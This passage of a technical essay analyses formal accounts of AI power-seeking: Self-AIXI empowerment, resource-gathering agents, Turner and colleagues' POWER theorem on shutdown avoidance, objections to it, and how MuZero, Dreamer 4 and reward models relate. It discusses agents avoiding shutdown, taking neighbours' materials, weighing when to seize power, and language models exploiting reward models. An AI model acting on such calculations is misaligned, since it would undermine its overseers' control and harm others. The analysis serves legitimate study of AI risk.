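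### From self-prediction to power

Hayashi and Takahashi connect this to Self-AIXI through the loss term. They take p to be the optimal policy π*, and q to be ζ, the agent's prediction of its own actions. The loss then becomes a sum, over the steps in z, of the divergence between the two policies:

D(π* ‖ ζ) = Σₐ π*(a | h) log( π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) )

The divergence is 0 when the policies are identical. They argue that as Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π*, so the divergence falls to 0 and variational empowerment rises to its maximum. They conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment as well as reward, and will seek control even when it brings no immediate advantage.

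But when the divergence reaches 0, variational empowerment equals the agent's true empowerment in its present situation, and nothing in the derivation implies that the agent will move to a place with more choices. In the hall, a better approximation raises the estimate from 2 bits to 3 without adding a door. If all the doors lead to the same room, empowerment is 0 even with perfect self-prediction.

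Taking p to be the optimal policy causes another difficulty, because AIXI takes its best action with certainty. If an observer already knows that the agent will take the fifth door, they learn nothing new about its choice from seeing the room, so the information term is 0 bits as well. Hayashi and Takahashi turn values into probabilities, so better actions are more likely but none is certain. Neither AIXI nor Self-AIXI chooses actions this way in its original definition.

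The divergence also enters the paper as part of a new rule for choosing actions. The agent takes the action with the highest

v(ha) − λ ln( π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) )

where λ sets the strength of the second term, which the paper calls regularisation. Hayashi and Takahashi describe this term as an established part of Self-AIXI, yet they also state that setting λ to 0 gives back the original agent, which simply takes the action with the highest v(ha). So even if the term did produce power-seeking, the result would apply only to a modified Self-AIXI.

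With a positive λ, the term fails to move the agent towards the optimal policy, π*, as intended. Suppose π* takes one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, while ζ gives each a probability of 0.5. If λ is 1, the rule subtracts ln 1.6, or 0.47, from the first action and adds 0.92 to the second, which π* takes less often. A negative λ would reverse this, and the paper makes λ positive in one place and negative in another. Whatever the sign, the agent can't apply the rule without knowing π*, the policy it is trying to find.

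Designers could still build an agent that seeks empowerment for its own sake. If they added 0.1 to its utility for every bit of empowerment, it would give up to 0.2 in other utility to be in a hall with eight useful doors instead of two. Hayashi and Takahashi's example of power-seeking is an agent like this. It prefers a region with many possible actions to one with few when both offer the same short-term reward. The original Self-AIXI would prefer the region with more actions only if it expected more reward there later. That is the ordinary instrumental reason for wanting control, and it doesn't depend on self-prediction.

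### Waiting to find out what is valuable

Not knowing its goals can give an agent a reason to keep its options open, without any extra term. Suppose an agent can bring about one of three outcomes, once. One is worth 1 and the others 0, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. If the agent commits now, its expected utility is 1/3. If it waits one step, it learns which outcome is valuable and can choose it, so its expected utility is the discount factor γ. So it waits if γ is above 1/3. With γ at 0.8, waiting raises its expected utility by 0.47.

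The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure of one outcome, committing is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.8, so it commits. In general, waiting one step to learn the answer for certain is worthwhile only if γ exceeds the agent's confidence in its best guess.

Waiting is worth less if the agent might not learn the truth at the next step. If it has a 50% chance of learning it and must choose then regardless, waiting is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.53. If it can keep waiting until it learns the truth, with the same chance at every step, waiting is worth 0.67.

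All this assumes that the agent judges each future by what it will have learned by then, as an agent with Dewey's mixture of utility functions does. An agent that judged every future by its present probabilities would value waiting at only 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27 and commit at once, like the drone that guessed.

Hibbard's self-modelling agent could do either, depending on what it is uncertain about. Under his scoring rule, people as they were just before an action rate everything that followed. Suppose the three outcomes are treatments, and only one will cure a disease. When the earlier people are shown the later world, they can see whether the patients recovered. They rate a cure at 1, so waiting has a value of 0.8 in the agent's record.

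But suppose the outcomes are three designs for a park, and people are about to change their minds about which they like. If the earlier people rate each design at 1/3, that includes the one later people come to love. The record then gives waiting a value of 0.27, and the agent builds a park immediately. It would wait only if the earlier people also gave high ratings to a future in which later people get what they want. So the rule that gives the agent a motive to block updates also removes much of its reason to wait for them.

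### An agent that only gathers resources

Armstrong describes an extreme case in *Resource gathering and precorriged agents*. The agent will eventually observe something it can't influence, such as a signal from a distant galaxy. It will then want either as many paperclips as possible or as few as possible, with a 50% chance of each.

At present, making a paperclip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the agent doesn't care whether anyone makes one. But it cares about its ability to make or destroy them later. Suppose it could make or destroy ten with its current equipment, and a hundred with a larger factory. The factory would let it achieve ten times as much, whichever goal it turns out to have. If it will learn its goal at the next step and γ is 0.9, having the factory raises its expected utility from 9 to 90. It has no other interests, so it has no reason not to take the steel to build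 the factory.

Even this agent wants only some kinds of resources. Armstrong points out that it would be desperate to head a committee that decides how many paperclips there should be, but would hardly care about the committee for staples. To get a purer resource-gatherer, he spreads the agent's belief over many utility functions, giving every function u the same probability as its opposite −u and simpler functions more weight. The agent then wants whatever helps with a wide range of goals. What it gathers first still depends on the weights, since it would prefer the paperclip committee if most of the weight were on paperclips and their opposite.

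An agent that learns human values would not normally start with such balanced beliefs. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to "health is good" and 0.01 to "health is bad", it already values each unit of health at 0.98. It has a reason to keep its options open where it is uncertain, but it also has a reason not to make people ill to do so.

Armstrong uses the resource-gatherer to repair his indifferent agent, which plans as if its present utility function will last forever. Suppose everyone knows that its function will change tomorrow. Somebody offers to take £1,000,000 from it today and return three times as much tomorrow if its function is still the same. The agent accepts and loses the money. To protect the agent's later interests, Armstrong adds a second part to its present utility function, which gives it a motive to gather resources for the functions it might have later. The designers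 choose how much weight this part gets.

It can also make the agent prepare for goals it will never have. Suppose the agent is certain that it will later want to protect forests. To avoid changing what the agent tries to do now, Armstrong gives each possible function the same weight as its opposite. The second part therefore gives destroying forests the same weight as protecting them, and the agent has as much reason to acquire chainsaws as seedlings.

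### Power as average optimal value

The best-known formal account of power-seeking averages over many possible goals in a similar way. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and what its actions do. A reward function R gives a reward to each state. The power of a state s is:

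POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy could obtain from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can settle permanently in the better of two states, its POWER is 2/3, and with three states it is 3/4. If instead exactly one of three states has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, a free choice among them has a POWER of 1, and being stuck in any one of them has a POWER of 1/3. These last two figures match those in the example of the three outcomes, before discounting.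 POWER assumes that the agent knows the reward function when it chooses, as an agent that waits does.

For an agent that already knows its reward function, POWER is therefore only an outside observer's average of how well the agent could do across the goals it might have had. But if the agent will learn its reward function after its next move, POWER measures how well the agent itself can expect to do. If every state has the same average reward and moves are deterministic, such an agent does best by moving to the state with the most POWER.

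Turner and colleagues give an example in which this makes a difference. A northern route leads to three possible final states, and a north-eastern route leads to two of the same three. The northern route has a POWER of 3/4, and the north-eastern route has a POWER of 2/3. But the northern route takes longer to reach the two shared states, so it is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. An observer who didn't know the agent's goal should therefore bet on the north-eastern route, even though an agent that didn't yet know its own goal should go north.

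They also note that POWER can exaggerate what a limited agent could do, because it assumes optimal choices for every goal. Suppose going left leads to two final states that the agent can easily reach. Going right leads to three, but there are so many possible actions that the agent has found a way to reach only one of them. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, right has a POWER of 3/4 and left has 2/3. If we count only the states the agent knows how to reach, right falls to 1/2 and left stays at 2/3. Hibbard's agent would learn figures that reflect what it knows how to do, because its record contains the results of what it actually did.

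### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions.

- After a, the agent must have a copy of every option it would have after b. A copy means that the options match once some pairs of states have swapped labels.
- The agent must be able to reach the states that follow a or b only by taking that action now.

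According to the theorem, if any reward function's rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, a is optimal and b is not in at least as many cases as b is optimal and a is not. This holds at every discount factor.

Exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For these agents, only the states where they could end up matter. Suppose a machine can be off forever, or go into a workshop and settle in one of two states there. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and being off is best in two of them. If the workshop has 99 such states, being off is best in only one out of 100 assignments. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid being shut down. By the same reasoning, most reward functions in the video game *Pac-Man* favour staying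 alive, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The paper acknowledges limits to this result. Trained systems are rarely optimal, most real tasks hide part of the environment's state, and designers don't pick reward functions at random. The paper also conjectures that optimal agents will accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but its theorems don't prove this.

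### Objections to counting goals

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorem supports much less than people have concluded from it (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). One of his objections is that an agent that gives the highest reward to being shut down will shut down, whatever most reassignments of its rewards would favour. He compares it with a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the ways to assign those two numbers favour robbery, but that doesn't make it likely that the person could have grown up with the numbers reversed. How likely an agent is to have dangerous goals depends on how people train it, which the theorem doesn't model.

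Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others. But they add that it might be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

In another of Thorstad's objections, designers add an imaginary place called Dreamland to the machine's world. Dreamland consists of 900 harmless states in which the machine only counts sheep. The machine can move freely among them but can never leave. The world also has 99 workshop states and one off state, so the best of the 1,000 states is in Dreamland for 900 out of every 1,000 reassignments. If the counting argument is sound, designers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if the agent treats all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument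 about shutdown fails for the same reason.

Both objections are weaker when the agent is uncertain about its own utility function. The probabilities are then part of the agent's beliefs and directly affect its choices. If the number of sheep makes no difference under any utility function it considers, Dreamland counts as a single outcome, however many states the designers put there. But the agent may not consider all reassignments equally likely, so we can't use the theorem to predict its choices without knowing something about its beliefs.

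*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim with weaker assumptions. It allows any utility function over final outcomes and compares the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about. If one choice makes available every distribution that another does, plus others, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to take it. Free information, for example, never narrows the range of available distributions, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

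Most real choices add some possibilities and remove others. Tarsney proves that, for these choices, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will prefer. Suppose there are three outcomes. With one kind of power, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other two equally likely. With another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each.

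| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Raising one outcome to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Which kind of power is useful to an agent depends on its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good one. An agent that doesn't yet know its goals might therefore know that it will want power without knowing which kind will be useful, unless it has some idea of what its utility function will be like.

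Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their utility functions won't change. His results can cover a learner with a fixed mixture only if each outcome includes both what the agent did and what proved valuable.

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, sees two opposing effects when an agent has random desires. An early action that leaves more choices open is part of more possible plans, so the best plan is more likely to include it. But these plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He doesn't know which effect is stronger in a given decision.

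### Keeping options open and taking resources

Keeping options open can make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would tend not to break a vase straight away, because an agent that leaves it intact can still break it later. Taking power from people is a separate matter, and they say they don't yet understand when an agent would do so.

Tarsney gives an example in which nobody loses power when someone else has it. A group of friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty. Power becomes competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

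An agent might then be tempted by near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because this is useful for nearly every goal. Tarsney expects the temptation to depend on what the agent could get otherwise. Suppose successfully seizing power is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that expects 0.95 without trying should try only if its chance of success is above 95%, while one that expects 0.2 should try if its chance is above 20%.

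An agent won't necessarily acquire resources just because they would be useful to it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that is uncertain about its goals might have similar scruples.

Suppose the agent with three possible outcomes has materials for only two of them. Its neighbours have the materials for the third and will use them up before the next step. With γ at 0.8, waiting without those materials is worth 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. Taking them would raise this to 0.8. If every utility function the agent considers subtracts 0.3 for theft, taking the materials is worth only 0.5, so the agent leaves them alone. If only one of three equally likely functions subtracts 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.1, so taking the materials is worth 0.7 and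 the agent takes them. It therefore matters whether the agent's possible goals share a penalty for theft.

The agent may also depend on its neighbours for information. If they are its only source and would stop talking to it after a theft, then an agent that stole from them would have all the materials but wouldn't know which outcome to choose. Its expected utility would be 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, even without a penalty for theft.

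If the neighbours would still have the materials at the next step, the agent has no reason to take them before it knows whether it needs them. Two times out of three, it will learn that it doesn't need them. Otherwise, taking them is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and leaving them is worth nothing, so it takes them. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 0.7) = 0.72, which is better than taking the materials now or never taking them.

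## How do these agents relate to practical value-learning methods?

Hibbard calls his agent a "formal framework analog" of DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program. Both learn from experience to predict how much reward will follow each action. But they predict different reward totals, which affects whether either could learn the benefit of a faster computer.

### Q-learning and the Atari player

The Atari player uses a form of Q-learning, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) explain in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning keeps a prediction Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. When the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, it calculates a target and moves its old prediction part of the way towards it:

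target = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far the prediction moves toward the target. Suppose the old prediction is 2, the reward is 1, the best action in the new situation has a prediction of 3, γ is 0.9, and α is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the new prediction is 2 + 0.1 × (3.7 − 2) = 2.17.

Only the reward of 1 comes from the game, and the other 2.7 is the agent's own prediction. Hibbard's observed values, by contrast, contain only utilities that the agent has already received. If a reward arrives after three actions, his agent counts it towards all three at once. Q-learning might first raise its prediction for the third action, then for the second when it next learns from that step, and then for the first. But Q-learning can learn from a single step right away, whereas AIQI, the theoretical counterpart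 of model-free learners such as Q-learning, has to wait until its returns are complete.

Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so Mnih and colleagues trained a neural network to make the predictions. The network takes the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one prediction for each action the game allows. The program stores its most recent million frames and learns from random samples of them. It chooses every action at random at first, and after a million frames it still chooses one in ten at random. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

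Q-learning can escape the left-or-right trap without any new visits, because its target uses the best next action. Suppose its stored experience contains ten visits to the right, nine followed by the bad action and one by the good action. It learns that the good action is worth 1 and the bad one 0. When it samples an old step to the right, the target is the larger of these two values, which is 1 without discounting. The value of "right" then rises above that of "left", which is 0.5. Hibbard's agent would still value "right" at 0.1, the average of the outcomes it observed.

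The same assumption can mislead Q-learning, as it did with the robot and the supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's example.

Q-learning can also become unstable because it learns from its own predictions. Suppose a network has one adjustable number, w. It predicts w for the present screen and 2w for the next one, and there are no rewards, so both predictions should be 0. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.9, the target for the present screen is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Raising w to 1.8 raises the next target to 3.24, and w keeps growing without limit if the network learns only from this step.

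Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that earlier combinations of Q-learning with neural networks could diverge in this way. They compute the targets for each round of learning from the previous round's network. As in Hibbard's first design, this delay makes each calculation well defined but doesn't guarantee that successive rounds will converge. In the example, w still grows from 1 to 1.8 to 3.24.

### What counts as utility, and whether hardware can appear

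The Atari player's utility is the change in the game score, which the game supplies, whereas Hibbard's final design computes utility from a model of people and their ratings. Mnih and colleagues altered the rewards during training so that every gain in score counted as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same settings for games with very different scores, but it removed information about the size of each gain or loss. Suppose a player has time to hit either three targets worth 10 points each or one target worth 100. The altered rewards total 3 and 1, so ignoring discounting, the program learns to prefer the three targets, even though they score only 30 points.

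The Atari player's actions are all joystick moves, so none of them can change its own computer. Adding an "upgrade" action would not be enough for it to learn the benefit of upgrading. Suppose an agent gets 0.2 per step on its old hardware and 0.4 on its new hardware, as in the earlier example, and the screen looks the same either way. The network then has to give both situations the same value, x. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0.2 + 0.9x for carrying on with the old hardware and 0 + 0.9x for upgrading, so upgrading looks worse whatever x is.

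If a light on the screen showed which hardware was running, the network could learn a value of 2 for the old hardware and 4 for the new. The target for upgrading would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, the same as the settled observed value in Hibbard's design. His agent doesn't need the light because its history already records the upgrade. So the two agents choose actions in similar ways, but the analogy is weak for the feature that led Hibbard to propose his design.

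### MuZero

MuZero, another DeepMind program, predicts more about itself than the Atari player does. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, needed a perfect simulator of the game's rules, but MuZero uses a learned model instead (see the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

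MuZero's network first turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second part of the network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third part takes a hidden state and predicts how much reward MuZero will go on to collect from there and which moves its own search would recommend.

Suppose the model predicts that one move brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 4, while another brings no reward and leads to a state worth 6. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the moves are worth 4.6 and 5.4. MuZero looks further ahead from both moves, simulating the more promising continuations more often. It runs 50 simulations per search in Atari and 800 in board games. If 40 of 50 simulations begin with the second move, the search recommends that move with 80% probability.

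The network then trains on the game. It learns to predict the 80% recommendation directly, so that the next search starts from a better guess, and to predict the rewards it actually received. The target for a position's value is the sum of the rewards from the next few steps and the search's discounted estimate of the value after them. If the next two rewards are 1 and 0 and the search then gives a value of 5, the target is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05.

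MuZero did slightly better than AlphaZero at Go without knowing the rules. It also beat the best earlier Atari program, which had no environment model, in 42 of 57 games. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning and removed the search. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, this version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. The comparison favours MuZero's design as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much MuZero's predictions about itself contributed, because the two versions differ in several ways.

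MuZero has a partial self-model, in the sense used for Hibbard's agent. It predicts its own values, as Hibbard's agent does, and its own choices, as Self-AIXI does. It does not represent its network, its computer or the number of simulations it runs. It learns to predict what a search of the usual size would recommend, but its input gives it no way to predict what a search twice as large would recommend.

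### How accurate is MuZero about itself?

Hibbard's agent needs to predict how well it would do after becoming more capable. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and another 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. They saved each agent at several stages of training, then used its model from one stage to predict the rewards it would get by acting as it did at another.

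Each model was most accurate about the agent's behaviour from the same stage of training. In the two control tasks, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same agents later learned. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, perhaps because those predictions covered only five steps instead of ten. He et al. conclude that planning with such a model can improve an agent only so far, since the model can't recognise a much better policy as better.

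An upgraded agent would act in ways its record doesn't include, so simulating its later behaviour with a model like MuZero's would probably give poor estimates. MuZero also can't use Fallenstein's shortcut of relating past upgrades directly to past scores, because although it improves throughout training, its input doesn't show which version of the agent played a given game.

He and colleagues also found that MuZero's predictions of its own choices make up for some of the model's errors. When they removed these predictions and let the search try all actions equally, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in *Breakout*. With the predictions, the search stays close to what the agent usually does, where the model is most accurate. Self-prediction makes the agent's planning more conservative here, whereas Hayashi and Takahashi attribute power-seeking to it.

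In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an additional network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go and the board game Gomoku, the pictures stayed recognisable for several simulated moves. In Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball soon blurred or disappeared. MuZero still played well because its search compares many simulated futures and can correct some of these errors.

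MuZero's training doesn't require its hidden states to resemble the world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that these states have no training target of their own, because the model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies. The model can therefore be useful for planning even if it is wrong about everything that doesn't affect reward. This is a problem for Hibbard's model-based utility functions. Suppose a patient who is cured and a patient who merely reports feeling well produce the same rewards. MuZero's model could use the same hidden state for both, in which case a designer looking for "John Smith is healthy" would find nothing in the model that matched it.

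### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Newer programs in this family predict the same quantities in harder settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists versions for random environments, complicated sets of actions, and learning from stored data. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trains one shared model to control simulated humanoid robots in many tasks, and the model's predictions of reward, value and policy depend on the task. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives a similar system a model that represents objects separately.

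Dreamer 4 is a related system that predicts both what it will see and what rewards it will receive. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to play the video game *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without any practice in the game itself. A single network learned to predict the next images, the players' actions and the rewards. Dreamer 4 then practised inside its own predictions, which also supplied the rewards, and learned to predict the total reward its actions would bring there.

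The evaluation task was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of 1,000 attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of attempts, compared with 11% for an agent built on a large vision-language model.

Hafner and colleagues separate the agent's world model from the network that predicts its actions and rewards. That network can use everything in the world model, but the world model can't use the agent's current task. Otherwise it might learn a false connection. Diamonds appear often in recordings labelled "find a diamond", so the world model might predict a diamond simply because the agent has that task. The separation lets the task change the predicted world only through the agent's actions. Hibbard's book also separates the two models, but for a different reason.

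| Agent | What it predicts | Source of utility | Could its hardware appear in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's agent | The utility that followed its actions | A utility function, in the end based on modelled human ratings | Yes, through the effects of past upgrades |
| Atari player | Future reward if it always takes the best action | Change in the game score | Only if its observations showed it |
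| MuZero | Rewards, its own values and its own search results | Rewards from the game | Only if its observations showed it |
| Dreamer 4 | Images, actions, rewards and values | Its own learned prediction of reward | Only if its observations showed it |

### Reward models

When Dreamer 4 practises in simulation, it maximises a learned prediction of reward instead of the reward itself. Developers of language models do something similar when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. They use people's judgements to train a reward model, a network that scores each answer.

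Typically, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. If the reward model gives the answers scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability P that people prefer the first answer is about 0.73. If people preferred the first answer, training widens the gap, and if they preferred the second, it narrows or reverses the gap. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 0 therefore has no special meaning, unlike the 0 that Hibbard's filter uses as a penalty.

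The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. They often subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, because the reward model is less reliable about answers unlike the ones people compared. Suppose an answer scores 2 but is now eight times as likely as before training. If the penalty is 0.5 times the natural logarithm of that ratio, it comes to 1.04 and leaves a net reward of 0.96. Dreamer 4's training includes a comparable penalty for moving away from the behaviour it copied from people.

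In this arrangement, the reward model learns what people prefer and the language model learns to obtain high scores, so the two meanings of "value learning" apply to different networks. The reward model is usually a separate program, and the language model receives neither its code nor its internal numbers, but it can still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the people who made the comparisons tended to choose longer answers, the language model may learn to write at length even when a short answer would help more. To corrupt the evaluators themselves, which is Hibbard's main worry, the language model would have to influence the people who make later comparisons.

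Some training methods add another network that predicts, from an unfinished answer, the score the finished one will receive. This network is the part of the process closest to Hibbard's value model, because it predicts the results of the agent's own evaluations. Other methods instead generate several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the average. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so training makes the last one more likely and the first two less likely. The extra network isn't needed after training, and with either method the finished language model produces answers without calculating a predicted score for each.

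So an agent can be well adapted to its evaluator without modelling it. The long answers might be only a habit. They might also come from information the network has learned about what the reward model favours, which the network could apply to new cases. To tell these apart, a researcher could tell the language model that a new evaluator prefers short answers, without changing the user's request. A habit would persist, but a language model that had a model of its evaluator could shorten its answers at once. The researcher would also have to rule out that the language model was following an instruction to be brief, for example by describing the evaluator without asking for any change.

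### What would count as self-prediction in a language model?

A language model can repeat what people have written about language models, so a correct statement about itself isn't enough to show that it has a self-model. A researcher can instead ask it which of two options it would choose, and later give it the real choice in a separate conversation. The accuracy of its predictions should then be compared with the accuracy of always guessing its most common choice. If the model takes the cautious option in 80 of 100 cases, always guessing "cautious" is right 80% of the time, so a self-prediction accuracy of 82% is little evidence of a self-model.

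A stricter test trains a second language model on the same record of the first model's choices, then compares how well each predicts what the first model will choose. If the first model predicts better, it may be using information about itself that the record lacks. If both do equally well, the record is enough to explain the accuracy. Hibbard's agent would pass the easier test but might not pass the stricter one, because all its knowledge of itself comes from its record.

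Predictions about ability are closer to what Hibbard wanted. For example, a language model could estimate its chance of solving each of 100 problems, first with its usual amount of computing and then with twice as much. If it solves 50 and then 65, an accurate self-model would have predicted both totals. A self-model based only on the usual success rate would have predicted the 50 but not the gain of 15.

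Even an accurate prediction might not affect what the language model does. In Hibbard's agent, changing a predicted value can change the choice. A researcher could check for the same connection in a language model by training it to make different predictions about its results and seeing whether its choices change too. The same test applies to preferences, since if the model rates one kind of task above another but chooses between them at random, the ratings don't guide its choices.

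### Evidence on acquiring resources

The game-playing experiments provide evidence about one part of Hibbard's argument, that more computing power brings more utility. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. These long searches worked as well with its learned model as with a perfect simulator. In Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Guei and colleagues found that very large searches could even make MuZero play worse, just as the faster computer did worse by finding the route over the collapsed bridge.

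An agent that could learn from such results would therefore have more reason to buy computing power for Go than for Atari. But neither MuZero nor the Atari player could buy any. The researchers set the number of simulations, so these results show how much extra computing helped, but not whether the agent would have sought it.

Dreamer 4 gathers resources. To reach a diamond, it has to collect wood and stone and make a series of tools, and it gets as far as a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of attempts. This is weak evidence for an instrumental motive, because the designers made many of the intermediate steps separate tasks with their own rewards, so the agent had a reason to collect wood even if it could not foresee the diamond. During the evaluation, they also gave it these tasks in a fixed order.

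Its discount factor of 0.997 would also discourage long investments. At 20 actions per second, a reward 20 minutes away has a weight of about 10⁻³¹. Suppose an agent with this discount could raise its utility from 0.5 to 0.7 per step by first spending some steps on an upgrade while earning no utility. It would accept only if the upgrade took at most 111 steps, or less than six seconds of play. If such an agent ignores an upgrade that takes a minute, the reason may be its discount rather than its self-model.

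None of these experiments isolates self-modelling as a cause of resource acquisition. In the most relevant comparison in the Dreamer 4 paper, the full agent did better than a version that only copied human play, especially on the harder steps. But both versions predict actions and rewards, and the full agent also practised inside its world model, so the improvement can't be attributed to self-prediction.

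To isolate the cause, researchers could train copies of one agent on the same tasks and offer each the same chance to give up several steps of reward for more computing power. One copy's record would show which hardware it had used at each step, and another's would leave this out. A third copy's record would also leave it out, but its designers would tell it how much the upgrade usually helps.

If only the first copy acquired worthwhile upgrades, knowledge of its own past performance would be the likely cause. If the third acquired them too, an accurate forecast would be enough, whether or not the agent had learned it by modelling itself. The researchers would also need to vary the number of steps an upgrade takes. In the earlier example with γ at 0.9, an agent that predicts its own values accurately should acquire an upgrade that takes three steps and refuse one that takes four, while an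 agent that has simply learned to collect hardware would acquire both.
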